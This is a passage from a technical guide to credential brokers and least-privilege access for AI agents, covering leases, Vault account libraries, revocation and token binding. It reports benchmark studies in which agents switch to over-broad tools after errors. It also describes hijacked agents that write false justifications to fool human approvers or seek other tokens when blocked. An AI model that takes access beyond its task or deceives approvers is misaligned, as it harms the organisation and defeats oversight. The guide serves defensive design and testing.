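The agent has read the task and knows its tools, so it might seem the natural judge of what it needs. Experiments suggest otherwise.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can do the job. Three are narrow and three have broader powers. The narrow tools first return a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark records whether it uses a broad tool before it has tried all the narrow ones.

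Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5. Errors made the use of broad tools much more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, the models chose a "skill", a written guide to one kind of job. In another, they chose tools for a skill that was already assigned. They failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the time on skills and 45.2% to 66.6% on tools, mostly by choosing something too broad. When a broader tool needed fewer inputs, the failure rate rose to between 75.0% and 97.8%. The models often chose tools outside the limits that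 the skill guides stated in plain language.

FORTIS counts any tool outside the reference answer as excessive, even one that is no more powerful, and it tests models without instructing them to prefer narrow access. Its rates of excessive tool choice are therefore probably higher than a well-instructed agent's would be. The tendency to choose convenient tools still matters for credentials, because a company-wide login is nearly always more convenient than one restricted to a single invoice.

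*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports 27,456 trials on eight models, run in October using the ToolPrivBench scenarios. In some trials, each tool had a label giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, the agent was instructed to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error, with or without the labels.

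The labels helped most with Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. Its rate of moving to a broad tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, and adding the instruction brought it down to 2.9%. Irrelevant labels about response times didn't reduce the rate for any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

However, on most models the labels alone mainly delayed the use of broad tools. The agent tried all three narrow tools, got an error from each, and then used a broad one, although retrying any narrow tool would have worked. With both labels and instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of scenarios without a broad tool, up from 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used broad tools, but it often stopped and reported the errors instead of retrying, which is inconvenient but fairly safe for a billing agent. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of scenarios without help.

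These numbers come from simulated tools with scripted errors, and Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition only once. Their labels also separated narrow tools from broad ones perfectly, which real labels wouldn't. The models are already a generation old, as the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels. Newer models may well behave better, but an organisation should test the one it uses before relying on any improvement.

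A credential broker could provoke the same behaviour, because a refused or expired checkout looks much like any other error to an agent. This is an inference, since none of these experiments included a broker. If the billing agent's lease runs out before it posts the notice, it might request access to every channel, or look for another token, as the PocketOS agent did. Reviewers can spot this in the broker's records as a refusal or expiry followed within seconds by a wider request.

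An operator can check for this by ending a lease halfway through a test task and watching what the agent then requests. The error message should give the cause and specify whether to renew the same access, wait or stop. The safest measure is to give the agent no access to broad tools. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, AgenTRIM limits which tools are visible to an agent at each step.

### The request form and who approves it

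Hartman's CB4A design has the agent sign a form for every credential it wants. The billing agent would submit one form for the database and another for the chat tool. Each form contains the details of the access, a request number, the time, and references to the agent's identity and the user's original instruction. The signature lets the broker detect any later change to the form.

The broker then sends the request to one of three tiers.

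| Tier | Which requests | Who approves | Billing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorised in advance and in line with the agent's past behaviour | Software, in under 10 milliseconds | Posting in the billing channel |
| 2 | Moderate-risk or unusual | A person, through a notification; no answer within five minutes means refusal | An unusually large correction |
| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person who also proves their identity with a security key or similar device | Deleting an invoice |

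Hartman wants requests to go to someone who understands them, such as the agent's owner or the team that runs the service. If that person doesn't answer, the request goes to a manager or a deputy. A finance clerk can spot an odd invoice correction that a central security desk would probably miss.

The broker doesn't compare the request with the user's instruction. It could therefore approve a hijacked billing agent's request to change a different invoice, if the policy covers all invoices and such changes are normal for that agent. CB4A also needs a reviewed list or a classifier to establish what the task requires.

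Hartman also overstates the protection offered by CB4A's rule that its software must ignore the agent's written reasons. Hartman concludes in the threat analysis that no risk remains if developers follow the rule. But second-tier notifications show the approver the agent's justification. A hijacked agent could write that the customer is threatening to leave and the finance director has already agreed, and the approver might believe it. The rule protects automatic decisions, but the risk remains for unusual requests that a person reviews.

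As a remedy, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) recommends that the system, rather than the agent, write the explanation the approver sees, using facts the system already holds. For the billing agent, the notification could show the accounts employee's name, the original instruction, the invoice number, and the old and new amounts. The agent's own text can stay in the log. An operator can test this by submitting an improper request with a false but convincing justification and checking whether any of that text reaches the approver.

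### When people approve everything

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has approved the last fifty prompts is unlikely to read the next one closely, and Sharma and colleagues warn that users who can't keep up turn on automatic approval.

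CB4A has four countermeasures against approver fatigue. It limits how many requests an agent can make in a given period, flags changes in the pattern of requests, and imposes a pause after a certain number of approvals in a row. It also occasionally sends harmless requests that look suspicious, to test whether the approver is paying attention. These measures have drawbacks. A hijacked agent can use up the request limit and block real work, a compulsory pause can delay an urgent correction, and too many tests add to the fatigue. Hartman accepts that technical controls can't fully solve the problem.

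It is better to ask approvers fewer questions. Of the 100 tasks that Sharma and colleagues used, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, so approving each call would quickly tire an approver. An approver could instead review the whole billing task once, including the invoice, amounts and channel, and the broker would then enforce those limits on every call.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose "elastic least privilege" for tasks whose access needs change along the way. The agent starts with a small amount of access and can borrow more without asking, up to limits its owner has set. Each minute of extra access uses points from an allowance that refills slowly. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The agent can see how many points access uses and can save points by returning it early.

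The weights rise as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted text, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate with outsiders. The system multiplies the weights by 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and by 3 when it has two. It always refuses the third. The system records what the agent has seen, so giving back access to sensitive data doesn't reset the count.

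This rule would block the billing task if the agent could read the customer's comments, because it would then have untrusted text, customer data and the power to change an invoice. If the database tool leaves the comments out, the task can go ahead. Reading, updating and posting would have a combined weight of 7, so together they would use 21 points a minute. A ten-minute loan would use 210 points, but an agent that finished and returned its access after one minute would use only 21.

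When the budget can't cover a request, the system asks the owner and adds any further requests to the same question. In a simulation by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, a hijacked coding agent tried to collect private code repositories one by one. It got eight before the budget stopped it, and the owner received a single request for 22 more, which looks far more alarming than a series of requests for one repository each. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers only to illustrate the idea. The budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, which does little to protect a file that the agent can leak in a second. The researchers therefore recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval every time.

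### What to measure before enforcing

An organisation can first run the system in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, in which the broker records what it would have granted or refused while the agent keeps its existing access. This provides no protection, so the trial should be short, but it shows how much of the agent's work the limits would disrupt.

| Measure | How to find it | What a bad result looks like |
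|---|---|---|
| Excess grants | The share of tasks that would receive a permission they don't need, with the risky ones listed separately | Most tasks get broad database access |
| Wrongful denials | The share of tasks that would lose a permission they do need | More than one task in ten, if the organisation adopts Noyan's limit |
| Approvals per person per day | The number of requests that would reach each approver, including the busiest | Approvers answer within seconds, or miss the deadline |

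An agent's past activity is a poor guide to what access it needs, because agents often use broad tools when narrow ones would do. Someone who knows the work should review a sample of tasks and decide which permissions each required, without seeing the broker's answer. If two sets of permissions would both work, the reviewer should accept either. The sample should also include poisoned task descriptions, which Noyan's test lacked, and a few leases that expire early.

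The three measures affect one another. If a company runs 200 agent tasks a day and its classifier wrongly denies 21% of them, its staff will get 42 extra requests a day. At Noyan's limit of 10%, they would still get 20. Loosening the classifier would reduce the requests but increase the excess grants. A reviewed list can reduce both for common tasks, so it makes sense to start with the kind of task that produces the most requests.

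## Issuing, renewing, returning and revoking access

After approving the billing agent's request, the broker opens a loan, which it must close when the task ends. Closing a loan is harder than opening one. The broker can mark the loan as finished in its own records at any time, but the agent loses access only when the service starts refusing the credential. The service may take seconds or hours to do this, or may never do it.

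### The states of a loan

Suppose the company's accounts software accepts only usernames and passwords from the company directory. The broker keeps a few accounts there and lends each one to a single agent at a time. An account is always in one of five states:

| State | What puts the account in this state | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The broker has set a new password since the last loan | The broker lends it to the next approved agent |
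| Lent | The broker gives an agent the password and opens a lease | The agent works, and may renew the lease |
| Returned | The agent reports that it has finished | The broker closes the lease and changes the password |
| Expired | The time to live runs out before the agent returns the account | The broker changes the password |
| Revoked | An operator or the broker ends the loan early, perhaps because the agent seems hijacked | The broker changes the password and ends any open sessions |

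If the directory is down and the password change fails, the broker should keep the account out of use and try again. Otherwise the next agent gets a password that the previous agent still has. A temporary token goes through the same states, except that it never becomes available again, because the broker makes a new one for each loan. The broker should log how every loan ended, since a rise in expiries usually means agents are crashing or failing to return credentials.

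### Where leases come from

Leases come from research on shared file systems. In the 1980s many workstations had no disk and fetched their files from a central server. Keeping a local copy saved time, but the copy could go out of date. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the server grant each workstation "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". During its lease, a workstation could use its copy without checking with the server, and the server needed the workstation's approval before changing the file. If the workstation crashed and couldn't answer, the server waited for the lease to expire and then made the change.

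A time limit is useful for credentials because it lets a broker recover an account from a crashed agent without a message from the agent.

Gray and Cheriton also studied how long a lease should last. Longer leases need fewer renewals, but they make everyone wait longer after a crash. Using measurements from a working file system, they found that a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of its level without leases. Total server traffic fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of its level with unlimited leases. Leases of just a few seconds gave nearly all the benefit. The tradeoffs are different for credentials, but longer loans are likely to follow a similar pattern, soon saving little additional work while exposure keeps growing.

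Gray and Cheriton designed leases for workstations that might crash or lose messages but otherwise followed the rules, so a working one stopped using its copy when the lease ended. A hijacked agent with a copied password has no reason to stop using it, so a lease on a credential works only if the service enforces it.

It is also better for a broker to save each lease to disk, so that it still has a record of it after a restart. Gray and Cheriton's server could manage without these records by waiting for the longest lease it had granted to expire, which took seconds. A broker that lends accounts for up to a day might have to wait a full day, or else change every password and break the tasks in progress.

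### Vault's library of accounts

HashiCorp's Vault can lend existing directory accounts in this way. It works with Microsoft's Active Directory and other directories that use LDAP, a standard protocol for reading and changing directories. An operator puts some service accounts (accounts meant for programs rather than people) in a "library". OpenBao's *LDAP secrets engine* documents the same design in the open-source fork of Vault.

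HashiCorp's *LDAP secrets engine (API)* lists four settings for a library:

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `service_account_names` | Which accounts agents can borrow | None; the operator must supply them |
| `ttl` | How long one checkout lasts | 24 hours |
| `max_ttl` | How long a checkout can last with renewals | 24 hours |
| `disable_check_in_enforcement` | Whether someone other than the borrower can return an account | Off, so only the borrower can |

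Setting either period to zero removes the limit, which could surprise an operator who enters zero hoping to turn lending off. The example in HashiCorp's *Create a service account library* allows 10 hours at first and up to 24 with renewals. That might suit an administrator's working day but is much too long for correcting an invoice. The billing agent's broker can request a shorter period for each checkout, and Vault will shorten any requested period that exceeds the library's limit.

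At checkout, Vault picks an available account and gives the borrower its name, password and lease details. When the borrower returns the account or the lease ends, Vault sets a new password. A highly privileged user can also force a return.

Vault identifies the borrower by its login token or its "entity", Vault's record of one identity across many logins. If forty copies of the billing agent share an entity, any copy could return an account that another is using, and the password would change in the middle of the other copy's task, so each copy should have its own identity.

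If the broker returns an account that is already back in the library, Vault reports success but leaves the account out of its list of accounts just checked in. The broker should therefore look for the account's name in that list, not rely on the success report alone.

Another problem, described in a HashiCorp support article, is that the first borrower gets the account's existing password, because Vault changes passwords on return rather than at checkout. The administrator who created the account may still know that password, and an old settings file may contain it. According to the article, Vault copies the password from the directory when the operator sets up the library. HashiCorp recommends elsewhere that the directory store only hashes (scrambled versions that software can't turn back into passwords), and it is hard to see how Vault could copy a password from such a directory, so the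 details may vary. Either way, the operator can replace the original passwords by borrowing and returning every account once before any agent uses the library.

### A leftover lease locks out the next borrower

The same article describes a worse fault. When a borrower returns an account early, Vault changes the password but keeps the original lease. When that lease reaches its end, Vault changes the password again, even if someone else now has the account. With one-hour loans, it could happen like this:

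| Time | Event | Password on the account | Password the borrower has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Agent A borrows the account until 10:00 | First | First |
| 9:10 | A returns it, and Vault changes the password | Second | None |
| 9:20 | Agent B borrows it until 10:20 | Second | Second |
| 10:00 | A's leftover lease ends, and Vault changes the password | Third | Second |
| 10:05 | B tries to log in and the directory refuses | Third | Second |

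B has done nothing wrong and has fifteen minutes left. It gets an incorrect-password error, with nothing to link the failure to A, which finished almost an hour ago. If B keeps retrying, the directory may lock the account. If the expiry also marks the account as available, a third agent could borrow it while B is still working.

The operator can recognise the fault by its timing, because the second borrower's failures begin when the first borrower's loan was due to end.

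HashiCorp advises users to set a period that matches the work and let it run out rather than return the account early. If someone does return an account early, nobody should borrow it again until the old lease has expired. Waiting avoids the collision but removes the benefit of returning early, since the account in the example would sit idle for 50 minutes.

A broker may be able to avoid the fault by revoking the lease instead of returning the account. HashiCorp's *Revoke a service account lease* confirms that revoking a checkout's lease forces a password change, and there should then be no lease left to cause a second change. The broker needs permission to revoke leases, which the agent shouldn't have. The broker also shouldn't lend the account again immediately, because Vault's success message means only that the revocation is queued.

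Instead of lending shared accounts, Vault can create a new directory account for each request and delete it when the lease ends, as HashiCorp's *LDAP secrets engine overview* explains. One agent's leftover lease then can't affect another agent's password. However, Vault needs an administrator account that can create and delete users, and some older software won't accept temporary usernames.

It isn't clear whether current versions of Vault still have the fault. The support article has no date, and HashiCorp doesn't seem to have announced a fix. Its current documentation still offers the library and says nothing about leftover leases. An operator can find out in about ten minutes with a library that contains one test account:

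1. Borrow the account for five minutes as agent A, and return it after one minute.
2. Borrow it again for ten minutes as agent B, and confirm that B's password works.
3. Wait until a minute after A's original five minutes end, then log in again with B's password.
4. Check whether Vault still lists the account as lent to B.

If the login fails or the account shows as available, the version has the fault. OpenBao users should run the same test. On Active Directory, the login should use Kerberos, the main Windows login protocol, because the older NTLM protocol can accept an outdated password and hide the problem.

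### Why a returned credential may still work

NTLM can also let a borrower keep using a password after an ordinary return. According to Microsoft's *New setting modifies NTLM network authentication behavior*, Active Directory by default accepts a user's old password over NTLM for 60 minutes after a change. Microsoft introduced this so that background programs could keep running until an administrator gave them the new password. It argues that this isn't a security weakness as long as only one user knows both passwords. A checkout scheme deliberately breaks that condition by giving the next borrower a new password while the last borrower still knows the old one.

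The period when both the old and new passwords work is easy to miss. Atlassian's *Users can log into Confluence* describes the same behaviour in the company's document-sharing software, where the logs show no errors or warnings because both passwords work. One Identity's *ad password reset natively but tpam does not report a mismatch* describes a customer whose password vault kept approving an old password for at least 15 to 20 minutes after an administrator had reset it. A broker that tests the old password over NTLM may therefore treat the change as failed when the directory is accepting both passwords.

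Administrators can stop the old password from working by setting its lifetime to zero on all domain controllers, the servers that check logins. This affects the whole company and could interrupt other programs when their passwords change. Changing the password twice on each return affects only the lent account, and it should also shut out the last borrower because the directory accepts only the most recent previous password.

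Changing a password may not end sessions that are already open, because many services check the password only at login and then keep the connection open or issue a session cookie. If the billing agent connects to a database at 9:05 and the broker changes the password at 9:10, the connection may still work at 9:30. Okta says that it doesn't end checkout sessions, and that on some kinds of system an active user may stay signed in after the access expires. To end the access completely, the broker has to make the service close the session, or all traffic has to go through a proxy that can cut it off.

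Changing a password also leaves other credentials valid. Okta's product changes account passwords but not SSH keys, which many programs use to log in to servers. If an agent added its own SSH key during the loan, it can use that key to log in again later.

Returning access is even less effective when users share an account. Oracle's *Working with Privileged Accounts* describes a product that can lend one account to several users at once and changes the password only after the last user returns it. If forty agents share an account and one fails to return it, the other thirty-nine keep a working password until that last loan expires. On a busy day, the account may always have at least one borrower, so the password may never change. Oracle calls this a security limitation and recommends sharing only for compelling business reasons.

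In Oracle's product, removing a user's permission prevents future checkouts but doesn't cancel the current one. An operator who suspects the billing agent has been behaving oddly has to remove its permission and also force the return of any credential it has checked out.

### Crashes, long tasks and empty pools

An agent that crashes can't return the account it borrowed. HashiCorp's *LDAP secrets engine* suggests a short lending period because a borrower that hasn't returned the account after 30 minutes has probably forgotten it or is "a dead instance". *AD Service Account Library Checkout & Password Retrieval*, a user's post on HashiCorp's forum, explains that Vault reveals the password only once, at checkout. If the agent kept the password only in memory, it has to borrow another account after it restarts, while the first one sits unused. An agent that crashes and restarts every minute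 could take every account in a small library.

Saving the password to disk would preserve it through a restart, but would create a worse problem. It is safer for the broker to detect the restart, end the old loan and issue a new one.

A crash or an expired lease can also leave a task half finished. If the agent was issuing a credit note when it lost access, nobody may know whether the credit went through, and trying again could pay the customer twice. An idempotency token, a unique label that the broker attaches to a request, solves this by letting the service recognise a repeat. He and Yu crashed their broker 50 times in tests. In 25 cases the crash came before the broker had called the service, and nothing changed. In the other 25 it came during or just after the call, and the broker used these tokens to find out what had happened. It recorded every outcome correctly and made no change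 twice. Where a service doesn't support such tokens, the broker should check the invoice before it tries again.

Some tasks take longer than expected. A Vault borrower can renew its lease as long as the total stays within the library's maximum, and the password stays the same. The agent should renew well before the lease ends, in case the first attempt fails. The broker should check that the task is still running and that nobody has cancelled it, because a hijacked agent can also send renewal requests. If the task reaches the maximum, the agent should finish its current action, return the account and make a new request.

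A loan can also end early because the agent's login to Vault has expired. Vault normally ends every lease created with a login token when that token ends. *LDAP Login Token TTL Should Not Affect Secret Engine Lease TTL*, posted on HashiCorp's forum in November 2025, describes an account that was lent for eight hours but revoked after ten minutes, when the login token expired. The logs show Vault revoking the account's lease 41 milliseconds after the login's. In an emergency, an operator can end all of an agent's loans by revoking one token, but the agent has to renew its login as well as its lease.

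Clocks cause smaller errors. Gray and Cheriton give a formula for the part of a lease that the holder can safely use:

usable time = max(0, granted time − travel time − 2 × processing time − clock allowance)

To work out how long it can rely on a lease, the agent should subtract the message's travel time, the time the sender and receiver each take to process it, and the most their clocks might disagree. If the broker grants 60 seconds, the message takes one second in all and the clocks might differ by five, the agent should count on 54 seconds. A five-second lease would be useless because these deductions add up to six seconds. If the service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, it will accept a token for 30 seconds longer than the broker's records show. When one server rejects fresh tokens as expired and the others accept them, its clock is the first thing to check.

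A library can also run out of accounts. When none is free, Vault returns an error and the borrower has to try again. The broker should queue the request so that the agent doesn't see the error, which it might mistake for a refusal and respond to by looking for another credential.

The number of accounts in use depends on how long agents keep them. Suppose agents perform 20,000 two-minute tasks a day, spread evenly over the day's 1,440 minutes. If they return each account on finishing, an average of 20,000 × 2 ÷ 1,440, or about 28 accounts, will be in use. If no agent returns its account and the library reclaims each one after 15 minutes, the average is 208. With Vault's default of 24 hours, it is 20,000. Real work comes in bursts, so the library needs more accounts than the average, but returning accounts promptly helps more than enlarging the library.

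### Rejecting a late borrower

Even an honest agent can act after its lease has ended. Suppose agent A borrows access to an invoice, reads that the customer has twelve licences and prepares to change the number to ten. Then A's computer pauses the program. While it is paused, A's lease expires and agent B borrows the same access. The customer has just bought more licences, so B sets the number to fifteen. When A's program resumes, it changes the number to ten over a connection it had left open.

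A could check its lease just before making the change, but the pause might come after the check. Kleppmann (2016) lists several ordinary causes of such pauses, including slow storage and programs competing for the processor. The network can also delay the request after A sends it. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

A fencing token stops a borrower from making changes after its lease has passed to another borrower. The token is a number that goes up with every new lease, and the borrower attaches it to each request. If A's number is 33 and B's is 34, the service records 34 when B's request arrives and then rejects A's late change. The developers of etcd, a data store that many large systems use for coordination, provide two small programs that reproduce the problem and the fix. Hazelcast, a data platform, includes a lock that issues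 these numbers.

The service has to check the number, but most chat tools and accounting packages can't accept one. The company's own tool server or proxy can do the check instead if every change passes through it. A's late request can still get through if it arrives before B's first one, because the tool server hasn't yet received 34. The broker can prevent this by sending the tool server the new number as soon as it opens B's lease.

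Fencing tokens protect against late requests but not against theft, because a thief could make up a higher number. The service still needs a credential to establish who is calling.

### Choosing a time to live

Every minute that a token stays valid after its task ends is a minute in which a thief could use it and the agent gains nothing. For the company with 20,000 two-minute tasks a day, the needless validity adds up as follows:

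| Arrangement | Needless validity per task | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tokens, left to expire | 13 minutes | 4,333 hours |
| 5-minute tokens, left to expire | 3 minutes | 1,000 hours |
| 15-minute tokens, revoked within 5 seconds of completion | 5 seconds | 28 hours |
| The same, but 1% of revocations fail | 5 seconds, or 13 minutes after a failure | 71 hours |

Prompt revocation removes more than 99% of the needless validity. In the last row, revocation fails for only 200 of the 20,000 tokens, but those 200 account for 43 of the remaining 71 hours. Once revocation is fast, making it reliable matters more than making it faster. A short time to live also limits the damage from each failed revocation, so the two measures work best together.

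Token-hours measure exposure, not the damage a credential could do. An hour of access to every customer's payment details is riskier than a thousand hours of permission to post in one chat channel, so the riskiest credentials should have the shortest lifetimes.

An organisation can choose a token lifetime by measuring how long its tasks take, finding the time within which nearly all of them finish, and adding the allowances for delivery and clock differences. If 99% of billing tasks finish within four minutes, a five-minute token is reasonable. The remaining 1%, about 200 tasks a day, can renew their tokens. With a two-minute token, a large share of tasks would need renewal, and each renewal is another point at which a task could stop halfway.

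Some services don't issue tokens that short. AWS's minimum is 15 minutes, so the first row of the table is the best result possible there from expiry alone. AWS has no command to cancel a single temporary token. An administrator can block every token issued for a role before a certain time, but that also cuts off other agents using the role. If 15 minutes is too long, the broker can keep the token and make the calls itself.

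Revocation often doesn't take effect immediately, because services may reuse the saved result of an earlier permission check. In He and Yu's tests, their broker, which checks for revocations every five seconds, began rejecting revoked approvals after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most. These figures cover only actions the broker hadn't yet started. An AWS token it had already issued would remain valid until it expired.

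A service that saves the results of credential checks and refreshes them every five minutes would take about two and a half minutes, on average, to notice a revocation. Across 20,000 tasks a day, credentials would keep working for a combined 833 hours after they were needed, even if the broker sent every revocation immediately.

The service also needs a rule for when it can't get an update. He and Yu's broker discards its saved answer after five seconds and refuses every request until the connection returns. This is safe, but a short network fault will stop every billing agent. A service that keeps using its last answer stays available, but an attacker who can block the connection can keep using revoked access indefinitely. Refusal is better for refunds and deletions. For posting in the billing channel, an organisation might reasonably accept a saved answer that is a few minutes old.

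### A return drill

The broker's records can't show whether returning a credential ended the access it gave, so the operator should try to get back in after the return. This test needs an account with harmless permissions on the real service, because a copy of the service may have different settings for sessions and old passwords.

1. As agent A, borrow the account for ten minutes. Log in by every method the service offers and leave a session open.
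2. Confirm that the session can read a test invoice and change it. If it can't, a later refusal proves nothing.
3. After two minutes, return the account and note the time.
4. Try the old password at once, by every method. If one still works, try it again every ten minutes until the service refuses it.
5. Try to read and change the test invoice in the old session, and keep trying until both fail.
6. As agent B, borrow the same account and confirm that the new password works. This shows that the refusals in step 4 came from the password change and not from a locked account.
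7. Log in again as B just after A's original ten minutes would have ended.
8. Repeat the drill twice, first killing agent A without a return and then revoking its loan from the broker.

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The old password works for up to an hour by one method only | Active Directory accepts it over NTLM | Shorten the old password's lifetime, or change the password twice |
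| The old password keeps working by every method | The change failed, or another borrower still has a shared account | Keep the account out of use until a change succeeds, and stop sharing it |
| The old session still works | The service checks the password only at login | Have the broker close sessions, or send the traffic through a proxy |
| Agent B loses access when A's original period ends | A leftover lease has changed the password | End the lease instead of returning the account, or create an account for each loan |
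| The account never comes back after A crashes | The loan has no time limit | Set one, and check that neither period is zero |

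## Binding a credential to its borrower and limiting what sub-agents receive

Most temporary tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. If the billing agent's token appears in a log file at 9:01 and expires at 9:10, anyone who reads the file before 9:10 can use the token from any computer until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of a thief who finds a token in a crash dump and reuses it to make a larger payment.

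A broker can instead issue a token that works only with a private key held by the agent's program. The broker first has to establish which program is asking.

### Giving a program an identity

A password could identify the program, but it would be one more secret to leak. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, relies on checks of the program and the machine it runs on. With SPIRE, the standard's own software, the billing agent gets its identity like this:

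1. An operator registers a name for the billing agent and the conditions a program must meet to use it, such as a particular machine, user account and software image.
2. A SPIRE helper program on the machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The billing agent's program starts and asks the helper for an identity. It doesn't present a password.
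4. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request and compares that process with the registered conditions.
5. If they match, the helper gives the program a private key and a short-lived certificate containing the registered name. It replaces both before the certificate expires.

The weak point is the list of conditions. If the operator specifies only a user account, every program running under that account can claim to be the billing agent. An operator can test for this by starting an unrelated program under the same account and checking that the helper refuses its request for the identity.

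SPIFFE also offers an identity token called a JWT-SVID, which Kasselman and colleagues point out is itself a bearer credential. Even with SPIFFE, anyone who copies one of these tokens can impersonate the agent it identifies.

Forty copies of the billing agent that meet the same conditions will normally get the same name. Their keys differ, but a service that records only the name can't tell the copies apart. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic employee, addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. It gives every agent its own identifier, which the platform never reassigns.

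### Tying the token to a key

Mutual TLS and DPoP are the two main ways to bind an OAuth token to a key. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client, here the agent, also presents one and proves during connection setup that it has the matching private key. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the token. When the agent later connects to a service, the service compares that fingerprint with the certificate the agent presents and refuses the token if they differ.

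This works well on a direct connection, but many companies put a proxy or load balancer in front of their services, which ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens another. The service then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. The proxy can pass on the agent's certificate in a request header, but the service must accept that header only from the proxy. Otherwise, an attacker who reaches the service directly could forge the header.

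DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, puts the proof in the request, where it can pass through a proxy:

1. The agent's program creates a key pair. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and a message signed with the private key.
2. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each call, the program signs a new proof that contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
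4. The service checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and refuses proofs that are old or that it has already seen.

The service can only detect a repeated proof if its servers share a record of the proofs' unique numbers. It will also reject otherwise valid proofs from an agent whose clock is several minutes wrong. Kasselman and colleagues describe a similar proof for SPIFFE-style identities. That proof can also include a hash of another token sent with the request.

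Many outside services support neither method. The billing company can still use these methods on the connections it controls, which run from the agent to the company's tool server and chat proxy. The chat tool's long-lived token remains a bearer token, but it stays inside the proxy, and a thief who copies the agent's session token can't use that token with the proxy.

With either method, a thief needs both the token and the private key. A leaked log often contains tokens but should never contain the key. Hardware that signs messages without releasing the key makes the key much harder to copy.

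An attacker who controls the running agent can use its token without copying anything. If a planted instruction causes the model to call the invoice tool, the agent's program will attach the token and sign the proof as usual, because it can't distinguish a hijacked request from a genuine one. Keeping the key in hardware doesn't prevent this, since the program can still use it to sign. An attacker who can run code inside the agent might also have it sign proofs dated a few minutes ahead, then send them later with the token from another machine. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random number that the service recently supplied. Even then, the attacker can do whatever the token permits while they control the agent, so the token's scope still matters.

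### Narrowing a token without contacting the issuer

Suppose the billing agent corrects the invoice itself and starts a sub-agent to write and post the notice. The easiest approach is to give the sub-agent the same credentials. According to the minutes of a July IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli said that every request then looks as though it came from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In the billing example, someone who hijacked the sub-agent could also change the invoice.

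A capability token names the actions it permits, and some kinds let the holder add restrictions before passing the token on. The best-known of these is the macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a fixed-length code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but working backwards from the code to the key is impractical.

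The broker and the company's tool server share a secret key, K. The broker makes the billing agent's macaroon by using each code as the key for the next step:

S0 = HMAC(K, "loan 731")

S1 = HMAC(S0, "only invoice 4417 and the billing channel")

S2 = HMAC(S1, "until 9:10")

The agent receives the loan number, the two restrictions and S2. It doesn't receive K, S0 or S1. Before starting the sub-agent, the agent's program adds a restriction:

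S3 = HMAC(S2, "only post messages")

The sub-agent receives the loan number, all three restrictions and S3. When the sub-agent tries to post, the tool server starts from K, repeats every step and compares the result with S3. If they match, the server checks that the request satisfies all three restrictions.

If the hijacked sub-agent deletes "only post messages" and asks to change the invoice, the tool server processes the two remaining restrictions and gets S2. This doesn't match the S3 that the sub-agent presented, so verification fails. The sub-agent never received S2 and can't calculate it from S3. Rewording a restriction also changes the value the server computes. Adding "all actions allowed" doesn't help, because the request must still satisfy every earlier restriction. The tool server must also reject any request whose credential contains a restriction it can't interpret, or the sub-agent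 could end up with more access than its parent intended.

The billing agent still has S2, so an attacker who copies S2 from it gets the wider access. Anyone who copies the sub-agent's macaroon can also post with it until 9:10, unless a further restriction ties the macaroon to the sub-agent's key.

Every service that checks a macaroon needs K, and anyone with K can create new macaroons. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. Few outside services accept either format, so the billing company's tool server or proxy would have to check the tokens.

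Because an attacker may have hijacked the model, the program around it must add the restriction every time it starts a sub-agent.

### Asking an issuer for each narrower token

With OAuth token exchange, the billing agent's program sends its token to an issuer and requests another for the sub-agent. The issuer checks who is asking, decides what the sub-agent may have and signs a new token. The standard allows the issuer to narrow the scope but doesn't require it, so the company has to set its own rule requiring a narrower scope.

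Narrowing a token offline needs no network call, so work can continue when the issuer is down. That is a better reason to do it than speed, because the time saved is usually small. At the speed He and Yu measured for AWS tokens, an agent could get tokens for forty sub-agents one after another in under two seconds.

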